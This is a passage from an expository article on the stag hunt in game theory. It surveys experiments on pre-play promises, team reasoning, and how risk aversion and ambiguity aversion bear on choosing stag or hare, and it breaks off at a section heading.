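| Share of announcements that were "stag" | 85.5% | 81% |
| Both hunted stag after both announced it | 137 of 148 pairs | 32 of 130 pairs |

People promised to hunt stag at about the same rate in both games, but in Aumann's game they usually broke the agreement. Given how the others behaved, the most profitable policy in that game was to announce stag and always hunt hare. This fits Aumann's explanation well. The two games also have different thresholds, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the motive to lie. Without messages, however, the difference in payoffs had no significant effect on how people played.

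The first column is also evidence against tacit bargaining as a description of behaviour. Pairs reached the stag equilibrium 2 per cent of the time in silence and 70 per cent of the time with messages. If people could infer the agreement they would have reached by talking, the two rates should be about the same.

These results bear on the $10,000 bet as well, because someone who declines it gets nothing either way and so has no reason to lie about it. After both players had announced stag in the first Manchester game, they went on to choose it 96 per cent of the time. A stranger that reliable would make the bet worth about $6,300 on average. (The Manchester subjects earned £1 for every 1,400 points, so they had far less reason to hesitate.)

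Clark and colleagues then tried a third game, in which hunting stag together paid each player 1,000, and a hare hunter earned 900 if the partner also hunted hare but 700 if the partner hunted stag. A player who meant to hunt hare therefore had no reason to promise stag, so talk should have been at its most credible. Players mostly kept their agreements, but they agreed on hare almost as often as on stag (22 pairs against 25), and play moved towards the hare equilibrium. The case for tacit bargaining assumes that hunters who could talk would agree to hunt stag, but many players in this game proposed hare even though they could credibly propose stag.

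### Promises in Barcelona

Charness found that talking had a much larger effect in games with Aumann's structure. He ran sessions with 252 people in Barcelona, who played ten rounds with changing partners. One person in each pair sent a written message saying which action they intended to choose. The three stag hunts had thresholds from 2/3 to 7/8, and the one with the 7/8 threshold was Aumann's own game with every payoff multiplied by ten.

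| | Senders who promised stag | Choices of stag | Both hunted stag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message first, then action | 95% | 91% | 86% |
| Action first, then message | 82% | 47% | 38% |
| No message | – | 35% | 16% |
| Prisoner's dilemma, message first | 79% | 10% | 2% |

In the last row, "stag" means cooperation. With Aumann's payoffs, 77 of 90 pairs reached the better equilibrium when the message came first, and the rate was similar in the other two games. Most listeners trusted promises, and 83 per cent of them hunted stag every time the other player promised to.

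The prisoner's dilemma served as a check on whether people were simply keeping their word, and they were not. Only 7 of the 71 senders who promised to cooperate did so. People kept their promises when doing so was in their interest, provided that the other person believed them, which is the self-committing property that Farrell and Rabin described.

The sessions in which senders acted first tested Farrell's point about the order of decisions. Everyone knew that senders filled in their choice before writing the message. Of the 95 senders who had chosen hare, 63 promised stag, much as Aumann's argument predicts. Nearly all of those who had chosen stag promised it too. A promise of stag therefore raised the probability that the sender had chosen stag only from 47 to 57 per cent, and stag was the better choice for a listener only if that probability was above 80 per cent. Two of the six groups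 settled almost entirely on stag and two almost entirely on hare.

The strictest statistical test counts each group of six as one observation. In that test, sessions with the message sent after the action differed significantly from those with the message first, but not from those without messages. In less strict tests, even these later messages seemed to help a little.

Standard theory doesn't easily explain the effect of the order, because the listener can't see the sender's action in either case. A plausible explanation is that a sender who has not yet acted can form an intention while announcing it, but one who has already chosen hare can only decide whether to lie. Charness suggested that the reversed order draws attention to the self-serving side of the message, and that more sophisticated players might behave the same way in both orders.

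The reason the Manchester and Barcelona results differ so much is less clear. In Barcelona, Charness repeated the Manchester version of Aumann's game with one written message instead of two simultaneous announcements on a computer. All 120 senders promised to hunt stag, and in 101 of the 120 pairs (84 per cent) both players did, compared with 18.5 per cent in Manchester. The number of speakers, the form of the message and the pool of subjects all differed, and Charness drew no firm conclusion about which mattered.

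Two speakers sometimes do better than one. In an earlier experiment by Russell Cooper and colleagues, in which hunting hare paid the same whatever the other player did, pairs reached the stag equilibrium 0 per cent of the time without messages, 53 per cent when one player sent a message and 90 per cent when both did.

Aumann was therefore right that promises have a weakness, and people who have already decided to hunt hare exploit it. But if his argument is read as a prediction that talking will make no difference, the results from Barcelona contradict it. The results from Manchester also contradict it, though more narrowly, since messages there produced a small but statistically significant increase in stag hunting even in Aumann's game.

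### Varying the two kinds of dominance separately

Most changes to a stag hunt affect both payoff dominance and risk dominance. If a shared stag pays 6 instead of 4 in the 4-3-0 game, the advantage of the stag equilibrium grows from 1 to 3, but the threshold also falls from 3/4 to 1/2. If more people then hunt stag, we can't tell which change caused it. *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games* (2021) combined data from eight earlier experiments with a new one and found that people hunt stag more often when it is risk-dominant, but that this left much of the variation in their choices unexplained.

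A bonus of the kind that turned a safer stag hunt into Aumann's game can pull the two apart. Give each hunter in the 4-3-0 game an extra 4 whenever the other one hunts stag:

| | Other hunts stag | Other hunts hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Hunt stag** | 8, 8 | 0, 7 |
| **Hunt hare** | 7, 0 | 3, 3 |

The deviation losses are still 1 and 3 and the threshold is still 3/4, so someone who responds only to risk dominance would play both games the same way. But hunting stag together is now better than hunting hare together by 5 instead of 1.

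In *To Catch a Stag*, Jagau (2024) built an experiment on this kind of separation. One measure was of a player's own incentive to choose one action over the other, and a second, independent one was of how the player's action affected the other person's payoff. Participants made choices from lists and got no feedback, which kept each decision close to a game played only once. Jagau also asked them what they expected others to do.

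Both kinds of dominance had significant and independent effects on choices. A theory based only on deviation losses, or only on which equilibrium pays more, is therefore incomplete. This counts against both Harsanyi's earlier position and his final one, at least if we read them as predictions rather than as accounts of ideal rationality.

Differences in participants' stated beliefs accounted for their reactions to risk dominance and for most of their reactions to payoff dominance. When hunting stag together became better for everyone, people who switched to stag mostly did so because they expected others to hunt it, which made stag the better choice for them individually.

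This partly answers van Damme and Carlsson's objection. "It is best for us both" can give one player a reason to hunt stag if enough other people treat it as a reason, but no one can deduce from the payoffs how many people do. In some games, people also did not make the choice their own beliefs supported. Jagau attributed this to a minor role for either concern about the other player's payoff or social projection, the tendency to assume that others will choose as we do.

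## Reasoning as a team

Van Damme and Carlsson objected that the best plan for the pair isn't by itself a reason for either hunter. If they are right, a self-interested hunter can't conclude from the payoffs alone that hunting stag is the right choice. Each hunter's choice depends on a belief about what the other will choose, so the reasoning is circular. Assuming that both hunters are rational and know this about each other doesn't help, because a rational hunter who expects the other to hunt hare will also hunt hare.

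The difficulty remains even when the better outcome is no riskier. Gold and Colman (2018), in *Team Reasoning and the Rational Choice of Payoff-Dominant Outcomes in Games*, show this with a game called Hi-Lo. It is Hillas and Kohlberg's matching game with different prizes. Each player gets 2 if both choose "high", 1 if both choose "low", and nothing otherwise. High is both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, and almost everyone picks it in experiments. Yet the best response to low is low, so the players can't conclude from standard game theory that they should choose high.

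### Asking what "we" should do

Team reasoning replaces the question "what should I do, given what the other will do?" with "what should we do?" A hunter who reasons this way treats the pair as a single agent with a goal and ranks the joint outcomes by that goal. If the goal is the largest total payoff, two stag hunters score 8, two hare hunters score 6, and one of each scores 3. Hunting stag together scores highest, so the hunter does their part and hunts stag. This argument avoids the circle because it doesn't depend on a forecast of the other's choice.

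Gold and Sugden (2007), in *Theories of Team Agency*, set out the argument as an inference with explicit premises. Every member identifies with the group, which means they think of it as a unit pursuing a single objective. Every member wants that objective achieved as fully as possible, and exactly one combination of actions does this. This is all common knowledge, so everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows it, and so on. Each member can then conclude that they should do their part in that combination. For a group of one, this is ordinary individual reasoning, so Gold and Sugden, and later Gold and Colman, treat standard game theory as a special case.

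Gold (2014) points out in *Team reasoning and cooperation* that a team's objective need not be the sum of the payoffs. In the 4-3-0 game, the team only needs to rank one outcome above another when it is better for at least one hunter and worse for neither. Both hunting stag then comes first, both hunting hare second, and one hunting stag while the other hunts hare last. This ranking doesn't require comparing one hunter's satisfaction with the other's.

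### How a team forms

Robert Sugden and Michael Bacharach developed the two best-known versions of the theory. In Sugden's version, people decide whether to endorse team reasoning, but it requires them to act only if they have reason to believe that the others endorse it and will act on it too. In the stag hunt, a hunter without that assurance would not hunt stag for the sake of the team. Gold and Sugden compare this condition to a treaty that takes effect only once enough nations have ratified it. The assurance could come from a public announcement or from experience, such as living in a place where people generally give directions to strangers.

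In later work, Sugden no longer required the team to aim for the best outcome, only for a convention that gives everyone more than they could guarantee themselves alone. Gold and Colman note that this allows low as a solution to Hi-Lo. In the 4-3-0 game, this weaker requirement still favours stag, because each hunter can guarantee 3 alone and hunting hare together gives them no more than that.

Bacharach thought that people don't choose whether to identify with a group. They either see a problem as "ours" or they don't, much as people see a duck or a rabbit in the ambiguous drawing. He expected the "we" view to come more easily in games where some equilibrium is worse for both players than another possible outcome, as in the stag hunt. A suggestion such as "Would you like to dance?" can also prompt it. Talking could therefore help two hunters even if, as Aumann argued, their promises carry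 no information.

In Margaret Gilbert's view, people become a "plural subject" by exchanging commitments, openly or tacitly, and each then has an obligation to act accordingly. A hunter's reason for hunting stag would be this obligation rather than the payoff.

Philosophers have also asked what makes an intention collective. Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller proposed that an intention is collective when each person intends to do their part, believes that the other will do theirs, believes that the other believes this, and so on. Gold and Sugden object that people in any Nash equilibrium seem to meet these conditions. For example, two hunters who each hunt hare because they expect the other to would meet them, although they aren't cooperating. Tuomela and Miller add qualifications about joint goals, but Gold and Sugden find it unclear how these exclude such cases, and suggest treating an intention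 as collective when it results from team reasoning. On this view, a group can be an agent without having a mind of its own, since its members do all the reasoning.

### When the other hunter may not be on the team

Bacharach also considered unreliable teams, whose members can't be sure that everyone else is on the team. Suppose each hunter in the 4-3-0 game independently reasons as a team member with probability w, and otherwise hunts hare. Team reasoners know w but can't tell whether their partner is also a team reasoner. The team can therefore adopt only a plan of the form "hunt stag if you are a team reasoner".

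| Who reasons as a team | Probability | Total payoff under the stag plan |
|---|---|---|
| Both hunters | w² | 8 |
| One hunter | 2w(1 − w) | 3 |
| Neither hunter | (1 − w)² | 6 |

The stag plan's expected total is 8w² + 6w(1 − w) + 6(1 − w)², which simplifies to 8w² − 6w + 6. If team reasoners hunt hare too, the total is always 6. For w above zero, the stag plan is therefore at least as good when 8w² ≥ 6w, or w ≥ 3/4. It averages 5.72 at w = 0.7 and 7.08 at w = 0.9. Telling only one of the two to hunt stag gives 6 − 3w, which is worse than hunting hare for any w above zero.

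This is the same number as the belief threshold because a hare is worth 3 whatever the other hunter does, so someone who isn't a team reasoner gets 3 under either plan. The choice of plan affects only the team reasoners' payoffs, and each of them expects 4w from hunting stag instead of 3 from hunting hare.

In Aumann's game the two thresholds differ. The pair's total payoff is 18 if both hunt stag, 8 if only one does and 14 if neither does, so the stag plan is better for the pair when w exceeds 3/4. An individual does better with stag only if the other player hunts stag with a probability above 7/8. At w = 0.8, the plan raises the expected total from 14 to 14.64, but a team reasoner whose partner hunts stag with probability 0.8 expects 7.2 from stag and 7.8 from hare. Bacharach's team reasoner hunts stag anyway, while Sugden's would want more assurance.

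The difference is even larger in the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. The pair gets a total of 3 if only one player cooperates and 2 if neither does, so a Bacharach team reasoner who cares about the total cooperates even with a certain defector. Gold and Colman make this point with slightly different payoffs. In the 4-3-0 game, a lone stag hunt is the worst outcome for the pair as well as for the hunter, so a team reasoner has no reason to hunt stag with a partner who is certain to hunt hare.

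The match at 3/4 also depends on adding the two payoffs. If the team judged each outcome by its worst-off member, the three values would be 4, 0 and 3, and the stag plan would require a w of at least 6/7. According to Gold, Bacharach treated the team's goal as an empirical question but expected fairness to play some part in it.

Team reasoning therefore still requires assurance, but about how the other hunter reasons rather than what they will do. This change can help, because evidence that people usually see such games as "ours" is a reason to expect stag. But a hunter who is only 60 per cent confident that the other is a team reasoner should hunt hare, even if loyal to the team. Bacharach also allowed that someone could identify with the group without reasoning as a team member. If nine hunters in ten identify with the pair, at least five in six of those must also reason as team members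 for w to reach 3/4.

### Does the theory assume what it should explain?

Harsanyi and Selten made payoff dominance an axiom. A critic could say that team reasoning does the same with an extra step, since it assumes that people want what is best for the group and concludes that they will choose it. This is partly unfair, because team reasoning has consequences that the axiom lacks. It can explain cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma, where payoff dominance doesn't help because there is only one equilibrium. Bacharach's version also implies that the way a game is described can change how people play it.

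The criticism is stronger when it is about why anyone should identify with the group. Bacharach and Sugden agreed that means-end reasoning can't settle this, because it requires an agent that already has goals. Susan Hurley thought that a theory of rational choice should also cover which unit of agency to adopt, since individuals can see that a group would achieve outcomes they prefer. Gold and Colman reply that this judges the group by the individual's goals without showing why those goals should take priority. They think the case for identifying with a group probably has to come from morality.

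Even if one hunter accepts Hurley's argument and joins the team, the other may not. Under Sugden's version, if two hunters doubt each other's commitment, neither hunter's commitment becomes active, and both doubts prove correct. The theory explains why members of a team should hunt stag, but two strangers still have to find out whether they are a team.

### Other explanations for choosing stag

Several theories can explain a choice of stag without treating the pair as an agent. One is that people expect others to choose as they do, an explanation that depends on how alike the players are. Another is Stackelberg reasoning, in which each player chooses as though the other could anticipate their choice and respond optimally. Stag would then be met with stag, for a payoff of 4, and hare with hare, for a payoff of 3, so each player chooses stag. Players need not believe that the other can really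 anticipate them, but if they don't, it is unclear why they should rely on this reasoning.

Social preferences give each player some concern for the other's payoff. Suppose a hunter gives weight a to their own payoff and 1 − a to the other's. In the 4-3-0 game, this lowers the belief threshold for hunting stag from 3/4 to 3a/4, or 3/8 for a hunter who cares equally about both payoffs. Hunting hare together is still an equilibrium if both hunters have such preferences. In Hi-Lo, the two players always get the same payoff, so weighting the payoffs changes nothing.

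Caring about the pair and reasoning as the pair can also lead to different choices. Suppose a hunter wants to maximise the total payoff and thinks the other is 50 per cent likely to hunt stag. Stag gives an expected total of 5.5 and hare gives 4.5, so this hunter chooses stag. A team with w = 1/2 chooses hare, because the stag plan gives an expected total of 5 and the hare plan gives 6. The choices differ because the individual takes the other hunter's behaviour as fixed, while the team chooses a plan for both.

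Most team-reasoning theorists therefore doubt that any credible change to individual payoffs could lead to the same recommendations as team reasoning. *Cooperation fairness and team reasoning* (2021), however, argues that individual payoffs would do so if they included a motive to participate in the group's action.

Level-k thinking sorts players by how many steps ahead they reason. Level-0 players choose at random or pick whatever stands out, level-1 players respond to level-0 players, level-2 players respond to level-1 players, and so on. If level-0 players choose at random, everyone above them chooses high in Hi-Lo. But in the 4-3-0 game they all hunt hare, because a 50% chance that the other player hunts stag is below the threshold. Level-k thinking predicts stag in that game only if level-1 players expect at least three-quarters of level-0 players to choose it.

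### Experiments that try to separate the explanations

An ordinary stag hunt is a poor test of team reasoning, because someone who hunts stag and expects the other to do so could be reasoning as an individual or as a team. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008), in *Collective rationality in interactive decisions*, instead used five games with three actions each and a single Nash equilibrium, which paid both players less than the best joint outcome. Their 81 participants, mostly students, made one choice in each game, and the experimenters paid them in cash for one game picked at random. The last column of the table gives the best response to a partner who chooses at random, calculated from the payoffs.

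| Game | Chose the team action | Chose the equilibrium action | Chose the third action | Best response to random play |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 15% | 32% | Third |
| 2 | 57% | 40% | 4% | Equilibrium |
| 3 | 56% | 5% | 40% | Team or third |
| 4 | 86% | 7% | 6% | Team |
| 5 | 54% | 46% | 0% | Equilibrium |

In every game, most players chose the team action, although its lead over the equilibrium action wasn't statistically significant in games 2 and 5. Colman and colleagues suggested afterwards that some people may have chosen the equilibrium action in those two games because it was safer. Players chose the team action far more often in game 4 than in the others. Game 4 was also the only game where the team action was the single best response to random play, so some players may have been using level-1 reasoning. Level-1 reasoning can't explain the majorities in games 1, 2 and 5. Stackelberg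 reasoning doesn't lead to the team action in any of the five games.

Between 76 and 88 per cent of those who chose the team action expected their partner to choose it too. These people could expect to earn £1 more by switching, which would cost their partner £2 or £3. Their choice is strong evidence against pure self-interest, but concern for the partner could explain it just as well as team reasoning does.

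The same people also chose how to split money in four short stories. In a story about raising funds for charity, 59 per cent chose the option with the largest total and 35 per cent chose the one that paid them most. In a story about a prize draw, the figures were 23 and 54 per cent, even though the selfish option cost the other person more (£4 instead of £2). If people had a fixed concern for the other's payoff, fewer would have chosen the selfish option in the prize draw than in the charity story. The result fits Bacharach's idea that the description affects whether people think as "we", though a story about charity might simply make people more generous.

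Later tests gave mixed results. In *Explaining Focal Points*, Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010) compared team reasoning with cognitive hierarchy theory, which is closely related to level-k thinking, in coordination games played once. One experiment strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. Based on these results and questionnaire answers, they concluded that how people reason depends on the context. In *Focal points revisited*, Bardsley and Ule (2017) designed new games to distinguish team reasoning from best responses to random play, and their results were inconsistent with the random-play explanation.

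Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014) used larger games for which the theories made different predictions. Level-1 reasoning predicted choices best, but Stackelberg and team reasoning each also explained some of them. Butler (2012) tested Bacharach's formula in games that included stag hunts. The choices were broadly consistent with team reasoning, but the value of w calculated for each game didn't predict how many people made the team choice.

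## Caution: risk aversion, worst cases and unknown odds

Hunting hare is the cautious choice in a stag hunt, but "cautious" can mean several things. A hare hunter may want to avoid the worst payoff above all else, dislike gambling with money, or distrust their own estimate of what the other hunter will do. These attitudes lead to different choices in the same game, and some of those choices differ from the one risk dominance selects.

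### The worst payoff and the worst mistake

Maximin is the rule of choosing the action whose worst possible payoff is highest. In the 4-3-0 game, the worst payoff is 0 from hunting stag and 3 from hunting hare, so maximin selects hare. It still selects hare if a hare pays only 1, although the belief threshold is then 1/4 and stag is risk-dominant. As long as hare is safe and pays more than hunting stag alone, maximin selects it regardless of how much a shared stag is worth or how likely the other hunter is to help.

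Minimax regret also uses no probabilities, but it compares actions by regret, the gap between the payoff a hunter got and the payoff of the best response. Someone who hunts hare while the other hunts stag gets 3 instead of 4, a regret of 1. Someone who hunts stag while the other hunts hare gets 0 instead of 3, a regret of 3. The rule selects the action with the smaller maximum regret, which is hare.

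These regrets equal the deviation losses. A player who hunts hare against a stag hunter has regret d(stag), the loss from deviating unilaterally from the stag equilibrium. A player who hunts stag against a hare hunter has regret d(hare), the corresponding loss at the hare equilibrium. Hare's maximum regret is therefore d(stag) and stag's is d(hare), so minimax regret selects stag when d(stag) > d(hare). In a symmetric game with two actions, this is also the condition for stag to be risk-dominant. When a hare is worth 1, the losses are 3 at the stag equilibrium and 1 at the hare equilibrium, so minimax regret selects stag, while maximin still selects hare.

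The match with risk dominance can fail when the hunters have different payoffs. In the earlier game with unequal hunters, the first hunter loses more by deviating from the hare equilibrium, and the second loses more by deviating from the stag equilibrium. Under minimax regret, the first therefore hunts hare and the second hunts stag, whereas risk dominance selects stag for both. The match also depends on choosing one action outright. If a hunter in the 4-3-0 game can randomise and hunts stag with probability p, the expected regret is 1 − p against a stag hunter and 3p against a hare hunter. The larger of these is smallest at p = 1/4, so the hunter minimises maximum expected regret by mixing the two actions.

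### Risk aversion changes the payoffs

A risk-averse person prefers a sure amount of money to a gamble with the same average. Economists represent this with a utility function in which each extra dollar adds less than the one before. Suppose a shared stag is worth $9 to each hunter, a hare is always worth $4, and a lone stag hunter gets nothing. A hunter who cares only about the average payoff in money hunts stag when 9q ≥ 4, so the threshold is 4/9. If the hunter's utility is the square root of the money, the payoffs become 3, 2 and 0. The hunter then hunts stag only when 3q ≥ 2, which raises the threshold to 2/3.

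This changes which action is risk-dominant. In dollars, the loss from deviating is 5 at the stag equilibrium and 4 at the hare equilibrium, so stag is risk-dominant. In utility, the losses are 1 and 2, so hare is risk-dominant. Any risk-averse utility function raises the threshold in this game, because it raises the value of a sure $4 relative to a chance of $9. Hunting stag together remains payoff-dominant.

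The 4-3-0 game needs no such correction. Its numbers already measure how much a hunter values each result, so the hare's value of 3 reflects any dislike of gambling. Taking square roots of 4 and 3 would count the same caution twice and raise the threshold from 0.75 to about 0.87. Experimenters have a harder problem, since they pay people in money and can't observe utilities.

### Ambiguity aversion discounts the belief

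Ambiguity is uncertainty to which a player cannot attach a single probability. Ellsberg's standard example, from 1961, is an urn with 30 red balls and 60 others that are blue or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet on red than on blue, which suggests they think fewer than 30 balls are blue. But the same people would rather bet on "blue or yellow" than on "red or yellow", which suggests they think more than 30 are blue. No single probability of drawing blue can justify both choices, which people seem to make because they prefer bets whose odds they know.

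A stranger's choice in a stag hunt also has unknown odds. Suppose a hunter estimates that the other will hunt stag with probability q, but trusts this estimate only with weight 1 − e and assumes the worst with weight e. In the 4-3-0 game, stag is then worth

(1 − e) × 4q + e × 0 = 4(1 − e)q,

while hare is still worth 3. The hunter chooses stag when (1 − e)q ≥ 3/4. With q = 0.9, 1 − e must be at least 5/6, so e can be at most 1/6. Even a hunter whose estimate is 100 per cent chooses hare if e is above 1/4. At e = 0 the hunter maximises the expected payoff, and at e = 1 the hunter follows maximin.

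Risk aversion raises the threshold, then, while ambiguity aversion lowers the number that has to reach it. The game with prizes of $9, $4 and nothing shows how far the different kinds of caution can diverge, here for hunters who all think that q = 0.6:

| Hunter | Stag | Hare | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises average money | 5.40 | 4.00 | Stag |
| Risk-averse, with square-root utility | 1.80 | 2.00 | Hare |
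| Ambiguity-averse, with e = 0.2 | 4.32 | 4.00 | Stag |
| Maximin (worst payoff) | 0 | 4 | Hare |
| Minimax regret (largest regret, lower is better) | 4 | 5 | Stag |

The risk-averse and ambiguity-averse hunters can also switch choices. With q = 0.7 and e = 0.4, the risk-averse hunter chooses stag (2.1 against 2) and the ambiguity-averse hunter chooses hare (3.78 against 4).

### When both players have doubts

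Eichberger and Kelsey (2013), in *Optimism and Pessimism in Games*, extended this idea from one player's choice to an equilibrium. They also allowed for people who respond to unknown odds by hoping for the best. In the version of their model closest to the calculation above, an action is worth

(1 − e) × expected payoff + e × m × worst payoff + e × (1 − m) × best payoff.

Here e measures how much ambiguity the player perceives, and m measures pessimism, from 0 for a pure optimist to 1 for a pure pessimist.

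In an equilibrium under ambiguity, each player expects the others to choose only best responses, given what those others believe. But the player also gives some weight to the best and worst payoffs, even if these result from actions the player doesn't expect. Eichberger and Kelsey suggest that this weight may reflect doubts about whether the opponent is rational, or about whether the player has understood the game.

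Both equilibria of the 4-3-0 game survive a little ambiguity. Hare always pays 3. If each hunter expects the other to hunt stag, stag is worth 4(1 − em), which is at least 3 when em ≤ 1/4. If each expects the other to hunt hare, stag is worth 4e(1 − m), which is at most 3 when e(1 − m) ≤ 3/4. Pure pessimists therefore stop hunting stag once e exceeds 1/4, and pure optimists stop hunting hare once e exceeds 3/4.

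Eichberger and Kelsey proved a general result of this kind for games in which each player gains when others choose higher actions and then has more reason to choose a higher action too. With enough ambiguity, only one equilibrium remains, in which players choose low actions if they are sufficiently pessimistic and high actions if they are sufficiently optimistic. This happens because players who doubt their beliefs respond less to what they expect of each other, and the stag hunt has two equilibria only because each hunter responds to what he expects of the other.

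But ambiguity doesn't generally select the risk-dominant equilibrium. If a hare is worth 1, pure pessimists end up hunting hare once e exceeds 3/4, even though stag is risk-dominant. Ambiguity does select the risk-dominant equilibrium when players are halfway between optimism and pessimism and have no confidence in their estimate, because they then give equal weight to an action's best and worst payoffs. In a two-action game, this is the same as the 50-50 test.

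A weakness of the theory is that it takes e and m as given. In equilibrium, the hunters predict each other correctly and yet keep their doubts. This makes sense for strangers who meet once, but it is harder to justify for hunters who have caught a stag together every week for a year. Optimism also undermines the usual proofs that an equilibrium exists. Eichberger and Kelsey proved existence only for games with the structure just described. Hartmann and Kelsey (2024) have since given a fully general proof for another concept of equilibrium under ambiguity, in which players consider several probability distributions.

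### Does risk aversion explain hare hunting?

In *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games*, Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim designed an experiment that could remove the effect of risk aversion. In each of 15 rounds, students at Brown University played 16 different stag hunts with a new partner. Two stag hunters always got 90 points each, and two hare hunters always got 60 each. When the players chose differently, the stag hunter got between 10 and 40 points and the hare hunter between 25 and 85. One randomly chosen game in one round determined their earnings.

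For 70 of the students, 100 points were worth $35, while for another 70, each point was a 1 per cent chance of winning $35. Someone who maximises expected utility values a 90 per cent chance of a fixed prize one and a half times as much as a 60 per cent chance, however risk-averse they are about money. Paying in chances, a method that Roth and Malouf introduced in 1979, therefore allows the points to be treated as utilities. If risk aversion were a major reason for hunting hare, the two groups should have played differently.

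They played almost identically. The difference was statistically significant in 3 of the 16 games in the first round and in none of them in the last. Data from eight earlier experiments, with 970 subjects, also showed no consistent effect of paying in chances. This is good evidence that risk aversion matters little when the stakes are around $35, but it can't rule out a larger effect in something like van Damme and Carlsson's $10,000 bet, where a mistake costs $90,000. Ambiguity aversion also remains a possible explanation, because a player paid in chances still doesn't know what the other player will do.

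The table shows how many of the students paid in money hunted stag in the last round, with each game's belief threshold in brackets.

| Hare's payoff against stag | Lone stag hunter gets 40 | Gets 30 | Gets 20 | Gets 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 50% (0.80) | 21% (0.86) | 11% (0.89) | 9% (0.91) |
| 65 | 84% (0.44) | 36% (0.55) | 20% (0.62) | 10% (0.67) |
| 45 | 96% (0.31) | 80% (0.40) | 40% (0.47) | 19% (0.53) |
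| 25 | 97% (0.24) | 96% (0.32) | 91% (0.38) | 57% (0.43) |

Maximin fits these choices poorly. It selects stag in only two of the 16 games, where hare can yield as little as 25 and stag never yields less than 30, but most students chose stag in 11 games in the first round and 7 in the last. Minimax regret, which selects the same action as risk dominance here, fits much better. In the last round, the majority's choice matched it in 14 games, and the students split evenly in another.

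Still, the results varied a lot between games and sessions. Half of the students hunted stag in a game with a threshold of 0.80, but only 40 per cent did so in one with a threshold of 0.47. In the game with a threshold of 0.43, the share hunting stag rose above 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another.

Other groups played only one of the 16 games, either the one with a threshold of 0.40 or the one with 0.62. Both groups came to hunt stag much more often than the students who faced all 16 games at once. Neither risk aversion nor any rule that uses only the payoffs can explain this, because the payoffs were the same. Adding three more actions to these single games made little difference, so the number of options probably wasn't the reason. Dal Bó and colleagues found that, in the first round, students hunted stag more often in games whose neighbours on the screen had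 lower thresholds. Perhaps the surrounding games changed what students expected of their partners.

### Secure options and unknown odds in experiments

An ordinary stag hunt is a poor test of ambiguity aversion, because someone who hunts hare may expect the other player to do the same. Kelsey and le Roux (2014), in *An Experimental Study on the Effect of Ambiguity in a Coordination Game*, avoided this problem by using a game in which one player had a secure option, an action that pays the same whatever the other player does. Hare is also a secure option in the 4-3-0 game, but the secure option in their game was not part of any Nash equilibrium at the payoffs they tested.

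| | Left | Middle | Secure |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 0 | 300, 100 | 50, x |
| **Bottom** | 100, 300 | 0, 0 | 55, x |

The second player chooses the column and gets the second payoff in each cell. If x is between 100 and 300, the secure option always pays the second player more than middle. A first player who realises this expects only left or the secure option, and bottom pays more than top against both. The second player's best response to bottom is left, which pays 300, so standard theory rules out the secure option. Eighty students in Delhi and Exeter played the game, half of them as second players. But 73 per cent of the second players chose the secure option at x = 120, and 98 per cent did at x = 260. At x = 60, 30 per cent chose it, although randomising between left and middle in the right proportions would have guaranteed them an average of 75.

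In the equilibrium under ambiguity, pessimistic second players choose the secure option when x is above 300(1 − e). With an earlier estimate of e = 0.5, this threshold is 150, which is too high to explain the choices at 120. Kelsey and le Roux concluded that their subjects perceived slightly more ambiguity, with e around 0.6.

But much of the result doesn't require ambiguity aversion. The first players chose top and bottom about equally often. A second player who expected this would expect about 150 on average from left, so the secure option was the better choice at the four highest values of x, which started at 170. Only the choices at 60 and 120 need another explanation, which could be risk aversion. The round with x = 60 also came last, when some players may have got used to choosing the secure option. Kelsey and le Roux acknowledged that level-k reasoning could also explain the frequent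 use of the secure option. They proposed a follow-up in which second players face a computer that chooses top and bottom with known probabilities. Any difference from the original results would be due to the unknown odds.

The same 80 students also placed bets on Ellsberg's urn, and 38 of them made the pair of choices that no single probability can justify. But avoiding unknown odds in the urn was almost uncorrelated with choosing the secure option in the game. Eichberger and Kelsey had treated each person's attitude to ambiguity as fixed. If it instead depends on the situation, researchers can't use the pessimism a person shows in urn bets to predict whether that person will hunt stag. In *Strategic Ambiguity and Decision-making*, Kelsey and le Roux (2016) again found that ambiguity had a bigger effect in games than in urn problems.

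Experiments can also vary how well players know their opponent. *Ambiguity when playing coordination games across cultures* (Peryman and Kelsey, 2021) reports an experiment in which British and East Asian students at the University of Exeter played a stag hunt with payoffs of 60, 40 and 0, which has a threshold of 2/3. British students chose hare more often against East Asian opponents than against British ones, while East Asian students showed no significant difference. A larger e could explain the British result, since people probably find it harder to predict someone from another culture. A smaller q could explain it just as well, because British students may have been quite confident that East Asian students would hunt hare.

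To tell such explanations apart, experimenters have to measure beliefs as well as choices. Bruttel, Bulutay and colleagues (2022) did this in *Measuring strategic-uncertainty attitudes*, using a stag hunt in which two stag hunters got €25 each and two hare hunters got €20 each. If the players chose differently, the stag hunter got €5 and the hare hunter €15. The threshold is 3/5. Participants reported their beliefs about the other player and, for each action, the sure amount of money they considered equally good. They also valued lotteries with the same prizes, some with known probabilities and some with unknown ones.

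The median participant was not particularly averse to depending on another person's choice. Bruttel and colleagues cite an earlier experiment by Ivanov in which 32 per cent of subjects liked such strategic uncertainty and only 22 per cent disliked it. But the median participant was pessimistic in the stag hunt, giving too little weight to the better of an action's two possible payoffs. In a game where players do best by choosing different actions, the median participant was optimistic.

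Pessimism of this kind lowers the value of both hare and stag, because in this game a hare hunter also does better if the other player hunts hare. The effect on stag is larger because its payoffs are further apart. Moving a weight of 0.1 from the better payoff to the worse one lowers the value of stag by €2 and the value of hare by €0.50.

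## p-dominance and small doubts about the game

So far, both hunters have known the payoff table for certain and have doubted only each other's choices. Suppose instead that there is a 1 per cent chance that one of them has different payoffs and would hunt hare whatever the other did. Depending on what each hunter knows about the payoffs, this small doubt can mean that nobody hunts stag in any equilibrium, even though a stag hunter in the 4-3-0 game needs only 75 per cent confidence in the other. A doubt of the same size can't eliminate hare hunting in this way, as long as the hunters start from the same probabilities. This difference supports risk dominance without first assuming a 50-50 belief.

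### How much confidence an equilibrium needs

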